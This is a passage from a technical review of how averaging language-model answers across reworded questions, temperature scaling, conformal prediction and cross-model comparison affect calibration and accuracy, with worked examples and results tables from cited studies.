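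An average can also beat its best member over a set of questions, if different wordings fail on different questions. Suppose one wording gives the right answers to two questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each has a mean squared error of 0.41, while their average, at 0.5 on both questions, has 0.25. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models whether images were safe, using 15 wordings and two datasets. Their main score was the negative log-likelihood, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. For this score too, the averaged prediction is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the single wordings do on average. In 13 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset, it also beat the best single wording. However, the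 single wordings were very overconfident, which left a lot of room for improvement. For the wording with the median score, confidence exceeded accuracy by 18 to 34 points.

With more than two candidates, the identity still holds for each candidate and for the sum over all of them, but it can fail for the version of the Brier score that scores only the top answer. Suppose C is right, and one wording of the question gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, while another gives them 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. Both top answers are wrong with a confidence of 0.40, so each has a squared error of 0.16. The average gives C 0.35 and the others 0.325, so the ensemble's answer is right, but its squared error rises to (0.35 − 1)² = 0.42. Tests of factual knowledge often have dozens of candidates, so a tester who compares ensembles by their top-answer Brier score should also check their accuracy.

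### Why calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and two predictions each have a confidence of 0.8 and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When they agree, they are therefore right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94% of the time, but their average confidence is still 80%.

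When the signals disagree, their average is 0.5, which is the correct confidence. Overall, the ensemble is right 80% of the time if it breaks ties at random, but its mean confidence is 70%. Averaging two perfectly calibrated signals therefore makes the ensemble underconfident by about 10 points.

Averaging loses information here because agreement between independent signals is itself evidence. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) say that, ideally, one would combine the information behind the forecasts and issue a single probability based on all of it. Averaging the probabilities is a substitute when that information isn't available. They cite a 2004 proof by Stephen Hora that, for forecasts of a continuous quantity such as temperature, any weighted average of two different calibrated forecasts that gives positive weight to both is uncalibrated. They also show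 that averaging tends to make forecasts more spread out, which explains why it helps when the original forecasts were too narrow. *Forecast combinations*, a 2022 review of the field, likewise concludes that pooling can improve overconfident forecasts and make calibrated ones worse.

The size of the effect follows from the squared-error identity. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) compares a model's actual Brier score with its expected score, the score it would have if its own probabilities were correct. For a probability p, the expected score is p(1 − p). The actual score minus the expected score is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Compared with the members' mean scores, averaging lowers the actual score by the members' spread and raises the expected score by the same amount, so the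 difference falls by twice the spread. In the example with three wordings, the members' expected scores are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.113. The ensemble's expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240, which is higher by the spread of 0.127. If every member is calibrated and any two of them differ, the ensemble must be underconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) derives the same factor of two for scoring rules beyond the Brier score.

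Wu and Gales reach a similar conclusion from the confidence inequality. Suppose that each member's mean confidence equals its accuracy, and that the same holds for the ensemble. Because the ensemble's mean confidence can't exceed the average of its members' mean confidences, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its average member. An ensemble of calibrated members that is more accurate than its average member must therefore be underconfident. They confirmed this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, where calibrating the individual networks left the ensembles underconfident.

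McAfee and Barnes found the same with their El Niño forecasts. The ensemble was more accurate than any of its 100 networks, but for forecasts up to about three months ahead, its probabilities scored worse than those of the best network. The individual networks were already well calibrated, and averaging made the forecasts more accurate but could not make them sharper to match. Part of the loss came from training one network for all 24 months at once. When they trained separate networks for each forecast length, the ensemble no longer scored worse, but it was still miscalibrated.

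### Temperature scaling after averaging

Researchers usually correct an ensemble's confidence with temperature scaling. This method divides every candidate's score by one number, the temperature T, before the model converts the scores into probabilities. The same formula works on the probabilities themselves:

new p(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(k)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the candidates k. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. With T = 2, an answer at 0.6 against 0.4 becomes 0.55 against 0.45. With T = 0.5, it becomes 0.69 against 0.31. The order of the candidates stays the same. The tester finds T by trying values on questions with known answers and keeping the one that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood or ECE.

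The correction can be large for a language model. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) fits a temperature of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. That temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.80.

The example with two signals shows why the tester should fit the temperature to the ensemble. Each signal is calibrated on its own, so fitting them separately gives T = 1 and changes nothing. After averaging, the ensemble reports 0.8 when the signals agree, though it is right 94% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, which raises the reported confidence to match that 94%. When the signals disagree, the confidence stays at 0.5, so the ensemble is then perfectly calibrated.

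Rahaman and Thiery tested this order of steps on networks trained on CIFAR-100. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all 100 categories.

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 0.411 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 0.396 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.331 |
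| Average of the unscaled networks, then scaled | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.303 |

The single networks were overconfident, and averaging their predictions improved calibration. But after scaling had made each network almost calibrated, averaging raised the ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%. The scaled networks had an accuracy of 70.8%, so with an ECE of 2.1% their mean confidence was at most about 73%. By the confidence inequality, the mean confidence of the averaged predictions couldn't be higher than that, but they were right 78.4% of the time, so some of the increase in ECE was unavoidable. The Brier score still improved, from 0.396 to 0.331, which follows from the squared-error identity.

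Adding members can make the underconfidence worse. In another of their experiments, on ten categories with only 1,000 training images, the training method made even single networks underconfident. The ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for an average of four and 13.9% for an average of fifteen. Scaling after averaging kept the ECE near 3% for all ensemble sizes.

Whether the tester applies the temperature before or after averaging matters less, as long as the tester chooses it to minimise the ensemble's error. Rahaman and Thiery got similar results when they scaled all the networks by a shared temperature before averaging, but chose that temperature to minimise the ensemble's error. In Wu and Gales's comparison, scaling afterwards gave a lower ECE for all four types of network, but for three of them the difference was at most 0.25 percentage points, within the uncertainty of the measurement.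 Scaling afterwards also has a practical benefit, because it can't change the ensemble's answer.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt repeated the comparison on images, molecules, tables and news texts. Scaling each image network separately improved the networks' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. A shared temperature improved the ensemble's ECE on three of the four tasks, mostly by modest amounts, and sometimes worsened it on the molecules. Theory and the CIFAR-100 results therefore strongly support fitting the temperature to the ensemble, but the size of the benefit varies.

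A tester who has labelled questions may not need an ensemble. Weng and colleagues used labels to choose one wording and correct its confidence, and to correct the average of all 15 wordings. The single wording scored better for all seven models on new images from the same dataset, with a fifteenth of the computation, but the average scored better for six of the seven on a different dataset without refitting. Averaging seems most useful to someone who has no labels, or whose labelled questions differ from the ones they care about.

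### Wordings as samples of one meaning

The ensembles in most of these studies consist of separately trained networks. When a tester rewords a question, there is only one model, and the members differ in their input. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, offer a theory for this case. They assume that a meaning c has m possible wordings, t₁ to t_m, all equally likely. If Q(t) is the distribution of the model's answers to one wording, the distribution for the meaning is

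Q(c) = (1/m) × [Q(t₁) + … + Q(t_m)]

A test with one wording is then a sample of size one. As the tester draws more wordings at random, the average of the answers approaches Q(c).

The theory also separates uncertainty due to sampling from uncertainty due to phrasing. If answer A counts as 1 and answer B as 0, and the three wordings in the example are the only ones, the variance of an answer to a randomly chosen wording is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240. The average variance within a wording, which comes from sampling, is 0.113. The variance between wordings is 0.127, which is the same spread that appears in the squared-error identity. A little over half of the model's uncertainty about this question therefore comes from phrasing.

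This division tells a tester how to spend a limited number of queries. With n wordings and s answers to each, the variance of the estimated average is

(variance between wordings) / n + (variance within wordings) / (n × s)

For a question with many wordings and the same two variances, averaging twelve answers to one wording gives a variance of 0.127 + 0.113 / 12 = 0.136, or a standard error of 0.37. Averaging one answer to each of twelve wordings gives 0.240 / 12 = 0.020, or a standard error of 0.14. Repeating one wording doesn't reduce the variance between wordings, 0.127. In line with this, Cox and colleagues got better results from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by spreading twelve answers over several wordings, although they measured AUROC, not calibration.

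Q(c) describes only the model, so even after a perfect survey of wordings, a tester still needs questions with known answers to find out whether answers with an average probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, connect agreement between wordings with the probabilities that closed models hide. In their theory, rewording a question adds random noise to the gap between the scores of the top two answers. For a given wording, the model answers A if the gap with noise is above zero. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, an S-shaped relative of the normal distribution, with scale s, the share of wordings that produce A is

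share = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/s))

where g is the gap for the average wording. With s = 1, which the theory assumes, this is exactly the formula that converts two scores into a probability. A gap of 1.39 means a probability of 0.80, and 80% of the wordings will produce A. The tester can thus recover the hidden probability by counting answers.

If the noise has a different scale s, then s has the same effect as a temperature. With s = 2, 67% of the wordings produce A, and with s = 0.5, 94% do. More drastic rewording should therefore lower the measured confidence even though the model and the fact stay the same.

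Results from Yang, Chen and Pitas suggest that counting answers across rewordings of a question does not just recover the model's own token probabilities. If it did, the two should have been about equally well calibrated, but on multiple-choice science questions, agreement between rewordings had a lower ECE in eight of nine comparisons. They report that rewording mainly flattens the confidence, which reduces overconfidence. Accuracy also fell in eight of the nine comparisons, so the rewordings did more than add neutral noise.

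### Errors that every wording shares

Averaging can remove only the errors on which the wordings differ. Suppose five wordings of the Einstein question give the wrong answer, "Berlin", probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. The members' mean squared error is 0.811 and the spread is 0.001, so the ensemble's error is 0.810. The ensemble is as confident in the wrong answer as its members, and adding similar rewordings won't help.

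Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, write this as a formula. Each wording k has a systematic bias b_k, an error that returns whenever the model gets that wording, and a random error e_k that changes from sample to sample and averages zero. For K wordings, the expected squared error of the average is

[(1/K) Σ b_k]² + (1/K²) Σ variance(e_k)

The second term shrinks as K grows. The first term, the square of the average bias, shrinks only if the wordings' biases have opposite signs and cancel, so averaging does not reduce a bias that all wordings share. Sampling one wording many times does not change that wording's bias, while averaging over wordings replaces it with the average bias, which may be smaller or larger.

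Averaging cannot remove the part of the error that predictions share. If all errors have the same variance and any two have a correlation of r, the variance of the average of M errors is r + (1 − r)/M times that of a single error. With r = 0.5, averaging over five wordings leaves 60% of the variance, ten leave 55%, and no number of wordings leaves less than 50%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) measures this effect for 32 different language models that judged pairs of sentences. Averaging left between 33% and 45% of the variance in their errors, while 32 independent judges would have left about 3%. When a single model answers several wordings of a question, all the answers come from the same weights and training text, so they probably share even more of their errors.

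The right confidence for the two 80% signals also depends on how many errors they share. If the second signal is a copy of the first, it adds no information, and the right confidence is still 80%. If the signals are independent, it is 94%, and it moves closer to 80% the more errors they share. A tester who treated five agreeing wordings, each at 80%, as independent would multiply the odds of 4 to 1 five times and report 99.9%. For wordings of the same question, the plain average is probably much closer to the truth, and the underconfidence found in image ensembles may be a smaller problem. This is an inference, because those ensembles gain accuracy from differences between separately trained networks.

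### Assumptions that fail for language models

The inequality and the squared-error identity are algebraic and hold for any probabilities over the same list of candidates. The theory that treats wordings as samples depends on further conditions, which language models don't fully meet.

Some wordings of a question are more likely than others. People ask "Where did Einstein die?" far more often than "What was Einstein's place of death?", and training text reflects this. In a test, a program writes the paraphrases, usually starting from the original question and staying close to it, so they cover only some of the possible wordings. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) relies on the assumption that the program produces the same distribution of paraphrases whichever wording it starts from. A program that mostly swaps synonyms will violate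 this assumption, and the average will then depend on which paraphrases the program tends to produce as well as on the model's knowledge.

Different wordings of a prompt are not always interchangeable. Li and colleagues studied an extreme case, a robot-control model called OpenVLA that had been trained on only one instruction per task. It succeeded in 86% of trials with the original instruction and in 48% with a paraphrase. Choosing the most central of the actions proposed under three paraphrases raised the success rate to 53%, a gain that could be due to chance. All the paraphrases were worse than the original, so combining them couldn't restore the original success rate.

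Factual questions appear to fit the theory more closely. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) rewords questions from several datasets, including SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and has people check a sample of the rewordings. Rewording barely changes overall accuracy, but it changes many individual answers. We would expect this if most wordings were about equally good and led to errors on different questions, which is when averaging helps most. The results don't rule out errors that occur under every wording, because those errors cause no disagreement between answers.

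The candidate answers also have to be comparable. If two wordings produce "Princeton" and two produce "New Jersey", counting these as competing answers gives a confidence of 0.5. The spread then measures differences in the form of the answer, and the ensemble looks less certain than the model is.

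## Experiments on rewording and on adding evidence

A tester can keep the model fixed and change the wording of the question, the candidate answers, or the text that comes with them.

### Rewording the candidate answers

Jiang and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind for *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* They used T5, a model trained to fill in missing text, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question-answering datasets. UnifiedQA got 77% of the main multiple-choice questions right, but most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1, even on questions it got wrong.

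They suspected that some correct options were worded in a way the model found unlikely. In one item, a character named Addison has practised for months before a driving test, and the correct description is "devoted". The model gave "devoted" a probability of 0.04 but "dedicated" 0.94. Two further variants, "dedication" and "commitment", got 0.39 and 0.11. (The four numbers add up to 1.48, so they can't come from a single distribution. Each is presumably a share measured against the wrong options.)

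To collect such variants, the researchers used a program to translate each option into German and back, and kept the five most frequent results. They added up the probabilities of each option's variants and divided the sum by the total for all options. This method rewords only the options, whereas *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing* rewords the question.

They compared this with temperature scaling and with retrieval augmentation, for which they added the opening sentences of a Wikipedia article. They had first fine-tuned the model with a margin-based objective, which pushes the score of the right option above the score of each wrong one by a set amount. The last four rows of the table show results from experiments that started with the fine-tuned model. MMLU is the harder of the two tests.

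| UnifiedQA, 3 billion parameters | Accuracy, main test | ECE, main test | Accuracy, MMLU | ECE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 0.095 | 43.7% | 0.222 |
| Margin-based fine-tuning | 76.9% | 0.057 | 43.1% | 0.144 |
| … with temperature scaling | 76.9% | 0.049 | 43.1% | 0.075 |
| … with reworded answers | 76.7% | 0.051 | 42.9% | 0.122 |
| … with retrieved text | 74.4% | 0.051 | 43.2% | 0.130 |
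| … with all three | 74.8% | 0.044 | 43.1% | 0.079 |

The main result is a fall in ECE from 0.095 to 0.044. About three quarters of it came from fine-tuning, which changes the model rather than the input. Rewording the answers lowered the ECE modestly, from 0.057 to 0.051, and temperature scaling did slightly better with a single fitted number. On MMLU, scaling alone did better than all three methods together. On the main test, the same was narrowly true for two smaller models, BART and GPT-2. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA was an exception on MMLU, where both reworded answers and retrieved text helped it more than scaling did. On the main test, though, rewording made almost no difference for that model (0.034 before, 0.035 after).

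Rewording helped mainly with short questions. Candidates whose confidence moved at least 20% in the right direction came from questions with an average length of 187, compared with 320 for candidates whose confidence stayed the same. Using more reworded variants also helped, but going beyond ten added little.

The researchers fitted the temperature for temperature scaling on one group of datasets and tested it on another. The fitted value of 1.35 was too high for the test questions, where 1.13 would have been best, so the combined method turned some of the model's overconfidence into underconfidence.

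These ECE values are not comparable with most others, because Jiang and colleagues binned every candidate answer, not just the model's answer. Wu and Gales warn that counting every candidate can make the error look small. The error in the confidence a user would see could therefore be considerably larger than an ECE of 0.044 calculated this way.

### What retrieved text does to accuracy

Adding retrieved text lowered accuracy on the main test from 76.9% to 74.4% on its own and to 74.8% when combined with the other methods. Jiang and colleagues report no error bars, but the combined method also lowered accuracy on this test for the other three models, by 1.2 points for the large UnifiedQA, 2.1 for GPT-2 and 4.1 for BART. They state in their introduction that the methods can improve calibration "without sacrificing accuracy". That holds for temperature scaling, which can't change the top answer,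 and nearly holds for reworded answers, but it doesn't hold for retrieved text.

Part of the explanation may be that an encyclopedia doesn't help with many of these questions. Some are about short fictional stories or social situations, and a few sentences from Wikipedia can only distract from those. On MMLU, where the questions are closer to textbook knowledge, retrieval left the smaller model's accuracy almost unchanged and raised the larger one's from 48.5% to 49.3%.

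A better experiment controls whether the added text contains the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) does this by mixing helpful and unhelpful passages in fixed proportions:

- With ten passages that all lack the answer, calibration is worse than with no passages.
- With one helpful passage among ten, the model becomes very well calibrated.
- Ten more unhelpful passages make no significant difference as long as the helpful one is there.
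- With five helpful passages out of ten, calibration improves further on an English test set but gets worse on a Chinese one.

Unhelpful passages also lower accuracy on questions that the model answers correctly without them. So a search that finds nothing useful is worse than no search, both for the answer and for the confidence. Tests that use retrieval can therefore underestimate what a model knows, because the model may miss a fact that it would have recalled from the question alone.

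In the 2020 study, Jiang and colleagues retrieved one article per question by matching words and didn't check whether it contained the answer. ECE improved slightly while accuracy fell, possibly because irrelevant text made an overconfident model less sure of everything. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the 2025 paper's finding that confidence becomes more diffuse when all the passages are unhelpful.

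Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, reworded either the question or the accompanying passage by translating it into another language and back. They then trained a separate classifier to predict whether the model's original answer was right, using the model's internal representations of the original and reworded texts. On one pair of datasets, the classifier was right 67.4% of the time without rewording, 69.2% with a reworded passage and 66.8% with a reworded question. On another pair, the figures were 70.3%, 73.2% and 72.5%. Rewording the passage worked better than rewording the question both times, perhaps because the passage is longer and translation can change more of its wording. This design can't lower the model's accuracy, since the model's answer never changes, but it needs labelled questions to train the classifier.

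### Twelve answers, one to six wordings

Asking about the same fact in several wordings usually also means collecting more answers, so an improvement could come from the extra answers alone. Cox and colleagues rule this out by fixing the total at twelve: twelve answers to one wording, six answers to each of two wordings, and so on up to two answers to each of six. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and repeated each run five times.

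They call their outcome calibration but measure it by AUROC, which measures discrimination. Their preferred uncertainty score is how spread out the answers' meanings are when represented as points in space. This score can't be read as a probability, so the experiment can't show whether the model was overconfident or became less so.

| Wordings × answers | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama 2 base, TriviaQA | Llama 2 chat, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 base, Natural Questions | Llama 2 chat, Natural Questions |
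|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.692 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.702 | 0.783 | 0.711 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.711 | 0.779 | 0.729 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.720 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

For GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2, spreading the answers over more wordings raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05, several times the variation between repeated runs. Variety was also worth more than volume. On TriviaQA, one answer to each of six wordings gave GPT-3.5 an AUROC of 0.849, higher than the 0.835 from twelve answers to a single wording. (The tester still has to produce the rewordings, which costs something too.)

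The gain depended on the measure of uncertainty. Cox and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's answers to Natural Questions by plain entropy, which treats "USA" and "the United States" as unrelated. AUROC stayed between 0.54 and 0.55 no matter how they divided the twelve answers.

Rewording could have produced the changes in ECE reported by Jiang and colleagues merely by lowering every confidence by a similar factor, which would leave the order of the answers, and therefore AUROC, the same. In these results the order improved, so the extra wordings must have revealed uncertainty about particular questions that repeated answers to one wording had missed.

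Using several wordings raised the AUROC of the Llama 2 base model by at most 0.006. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was already 0.875 with a single wording, higher than the chat model's 0.836 with six. Cox and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents its uncertainty well with each wording, and that post-training may make a model depend too much on the exact words.

They support this with the share of the variance that lies between wordings. With two wordings and six answers to each, chance alone should produce a share of about 17%. On TriviaQA the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model, and on Natural Questions it was 26% and 32%. The chat model looks more sensitive to wording, but the base model is also well above chance, so wording affects it too. The difference could also arise because post-training concentrates the probability on one answer. That would shrink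 the variance within each wording and raise the share between wordings, even if rewording changed the answers no more than before. One pair of models from 2023 isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Sampling temperature compared with rewording

An easier way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature. The model's scores are divided by the temperature before each token is drawn, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. This changes the answers, unlike temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence afterwards.

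Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and two wrong ones 0.3 and 0.1. A single sampled answer is right 60% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 changes the three probabilities to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so a sampled answer is right only 47% of the time. Sampled answers also disagree more often at the higher temperature, even though the model has received no new information about the question.

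Cox and colleagues compared ways of varying GPT-3.5's answers, using six answers per question. Raising the sampling temperature improved AUROC but lowered accuracy. Rewording the question improved AUROC without lowering accuracy, as did two milder changes: adding irrelevant tokens to the question and varying the general instructions to the model. Rewording had the largest effect of the three. This fits the theory that a higher temperature only reshapes the distribution of answers for one wording, while rewording the question produces a different distribution.

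The comparison's baseline is weak because, in the runs without variation, the model answered one randomly chosen paraphrase six times instead of the original question. The result therefore shows that six paraphrases are no less accurate than one paraphrase. If the program's paraphrases were all somewhat worse than the question a person wrote, accuracy would drop equally on both sides and the experiment would not reveal it. A tester deciding whether to replace the original question with a set of rewordings needs a comparison with the original.

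### Changing the options or the examples

*Self-Ensemble* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the prompt by shortening the list of options and leaving the question unchanged. Its starting point is that small models make more mistakes when the list is long. On the science dataset QASC, Llama 3 8B got 92% of the questions right with two options, 86% with four and 73% with eight, with the same questions and right answers each time. Some of this fall is expected, because a longer list has more wrong answers to choose from.

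The method splits a question's eight options at random into two groups of four, has the model choose within each group, and repeats this with 20 different splits. Each option's final score is its average probability over the splits. On QASC, accuracy rose from 73% to 81% for Llama 3 8B, from 58% to 66% for Mistral 7B and from 69% to 78% for Qwen2 7B. Two standard methods that use labelled questions to correct the probabilities gained at most 6 points. This ensemble of prompts therefore made the answers more accurate, which repeated rewording often fails to do.

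Its effect on calibration is less clear. Xu and colleagues report that confidence rose on correct answers and fell on wrong ones, but they show only curves of how often confidence exceeds each threshold, and give no ECE or Brier score. With two groups, the scores also add up to 2 rather than 1, because the model's probabilities add up to 1 within each group. If the model guessed blindly among eight options, each would score 0.25 rather than 0.125, because it is compared with only three others at a time. This may explain some of the added confidence in correct answers. Anyone using the scores as confidences would have to rescale them and check them on labelled questions.

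Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, vary the instructions and the worked examples that come before the question. They tested Flan-T5, a post-trained version of T5, on classification tasks such as recognising hate speech, and compared three ways of combining the results. Take the three predictions from the earlier example, which give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1:

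- The **mean** rule averages all three and gives A a confidence of 0.6.
- The **majority** rule averages only the predictions that agree with the winner, which gives A 0.85.
- The **maximum** rule takes each answer's highest probability, 0.9 for A and 0.9 for B, and rescales them to add up to 1, which leaves both at 0.5.

The results follow this arithmetic. When the model classified party manifestos with varied instructions and examples, ECE fell from 0.476 to 0.354 with the mean and to 0.193 with the maximum. It stayed at 0.480 with the majority rule, which discards the disagreement that should lower confidence. The model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weights all categories equally) was only about 13%, so almost anything that lowered its confidence would have improved its calibration. The F1 score also fell slightly, to 11%.

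Li, Zhou and colleagues give an average reduction in ECE of 43%, and I would not lean on that figure.

For SST-2, a set of film reviews with two possible labels, the reported accuracy is 95% and the reported ECE is 0.907. With two labels, the top answer always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so at that accuracy the ECE can't exceed about 0.53. The calculation must use some other definition of confidence. The ranking of the three rules is more believable than the size of the improvement, because the arithmetic predicts that ranking.

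### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction does not need calibrated confidence. It gives a set of answers instead of a single answer with a confidence score, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

The tester starts with a set of questions whose answers are known, for example 99 questions. Each question's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. The tester uses the 90th smallest score as the threshold. If that is 0.85, the answer set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, the set contains the first two.

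The guarantee needs no assumption about the model. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If the model's probabilities are bad, the sets become large, but the guarantee still holds. However, it requires the new questions to resemble the old ones, and rewording can make them too different.

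*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, from October 2026, applies conformal prediction to reworded multiple-choice questions. The method averages each option's score over several wordings. A small classifier, trained on labelled questions, computes the probabilities from the model's internal state rather than taking them from its output. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B with the threshold set on original questions and tested on reworded ones, averaged over five datasets with six options per question. The last column counts the options that enter or leave the prediction set when the question is reworded.

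| Source of the probabilities | Sets with the right answer | Options per set | Options that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output, one wording | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Model output, six wordings | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Trained classifier, one wording | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Trained classifier, six wordings | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Nearly all of the reduction in set size comes from the classifier. A version that was never given a reworded question reduced the sets to 1.37 options. Averaging over six wordings made the sets a little more stable but had almost no effect on their size, and accuracy stayed at 80%.

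Averaging the model's own probabilities over rewordings produced sets that contained the right answer only 86% of the time instead of 90%, and that changed more with the wording. This is probably because the threshold came from averages over rewordings of original questions, while the test used rewordings of questions that a program had already reworded once. When the researchers also reworded the questions used to set the threshold, the sets from a nearly identical method contained the right answer between 89.7% and 91.1% of the time on all five datasets. A tester who averages over wordings should therefore set any threshold, or fit any temperature, on questions that have been reworded in the same way as the ones in use.

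### Asking different models

The answers to different wordings of a question all come from the same model, so they share whatever errors that model has learned. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) varies the model instead. It compares ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models of similar size, made by different companies. One of the five is the model under test. The method keeps that model's answer and uses the other four models only to judge how uncertain that answer is.

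The uncertainty score is 1 minus the average similarity between the tested model's answers and all five models' answers, including its own. Suppose the tested model always answers "Berlin" to the Einstein question. Comparing only its own repeated answers gives an uncertainty of 0. If one of the other four models also answers "Berlin" and the remaining three answer something else, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

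With the same number of answers, this raised the average AUROC on all ten datasets. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and smaller on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, the closest to a pure test of factual recall, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Judging by the starting values, repeated answers reveal little on hard factual questions, and even 0.58 is close to chance. The other models helped most where they were most needed, on answers the tested model gave consistently. Among the 5% of answers on which it agreed with itself most, other models disagreed clearly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

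The method works best on datasets where the models tend to get the same questions right, because when each model knows different facts, the others will often contradict a correct answer. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that if all the models learned the same mistake from similar training text, they will agree on it. The experiment doesn't include rewordings, so it doesn't show whether using five models works better than using five wordings. But only a different source of answers could catch an error that appears under every wording.

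Broader comparisons from 2026 did not find rewording to be the best method. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that need only a model's text output, on four models and four dataset settings. No method was best across all models and settings. Methods that compare candidate answers with each other generally did well, as did those that combine several signals, such as agreement and stated confidence.

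Their review also describes SPUQ, a refinement of simple vote counting that weights each reworded question by its similarity to the original, so that a rewording that strays in meaning counts for less. If three close rewordings with a weight of 0.9 each produce the original answer and one distant rewording with a weight of 0.3 doesn't, the confidence is 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.90, instead of the 0.75 from simple vote counting. The weights come from a general measure of text similarity, which may miss a one-word change that alters the answer.

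In one large test, comparing several answers clearly worked better than asking a model to judge itself. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 2,000 questions about tables. Three methods based on several answers reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.75, while stated confidence and P(True) reached only 0.52 to 0.57. The three methods also cut ECE by 50% to 70%. The model could read the answers in the tables, so the result may not apply to facts it has to recall.

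### When disagreement does not mean doubt

All these methods treat disagreement between answers as a sign of error. That fails when a question has several right answers. A model asked four times to name a city where Einstein lived might answer Bern, Zurich, Berlin and Princeton. Every answer is right, but the agreement is only 0.25.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tests this with 12,000 factual questions that have one, two, four or six correct answers. Variation among correct answers lowers the estimated confidence just as errors do, so a low estimate could come from either. The paper proposes adding up the probabilities of all the model's likely answers. This helps when a question has several correct answers, such as where Einstein lived. But if the question is where he died, which has only one, the sum could be high even when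 the model splits its probability among three cities, so the tester needs some idea of how many correct answers a question has.

Rewording a question can accidentally change what it asks. "Where did Albert Einstein die?" could become "In which building did Albert Einstein die?", and a program would count the correct answer, "Princeton Hospital", as disagreeing with "Princeton". An experiment can therefore isolate the effect of wording only if the meaning stays the same, which someone has to check. Even then, it shows that the wording made a difference to this model, not why. A model may fail on an unusual wording because it can't recall the fact from that cue, or because its answer to the usual wording was a lucky guess that depended on familiar words. In both cases the answers disagree and the confidence falls.

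## When combining reworded questions lowers accuracy

A model may answer a question correctly but get a reworded version wrong. In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues combined each model's answers to thirty versions of each question. This made confidence more reliable for all four models whose calibration they plotted, but lowered accuracy for four of the seven models they tested.

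### Thirty versions of each question

The test has 500 facts for each of 25 relations, such as place of death, capital and author. It excludes facts with more than one possible answer, so disagreement can't come from a question with several right answers.

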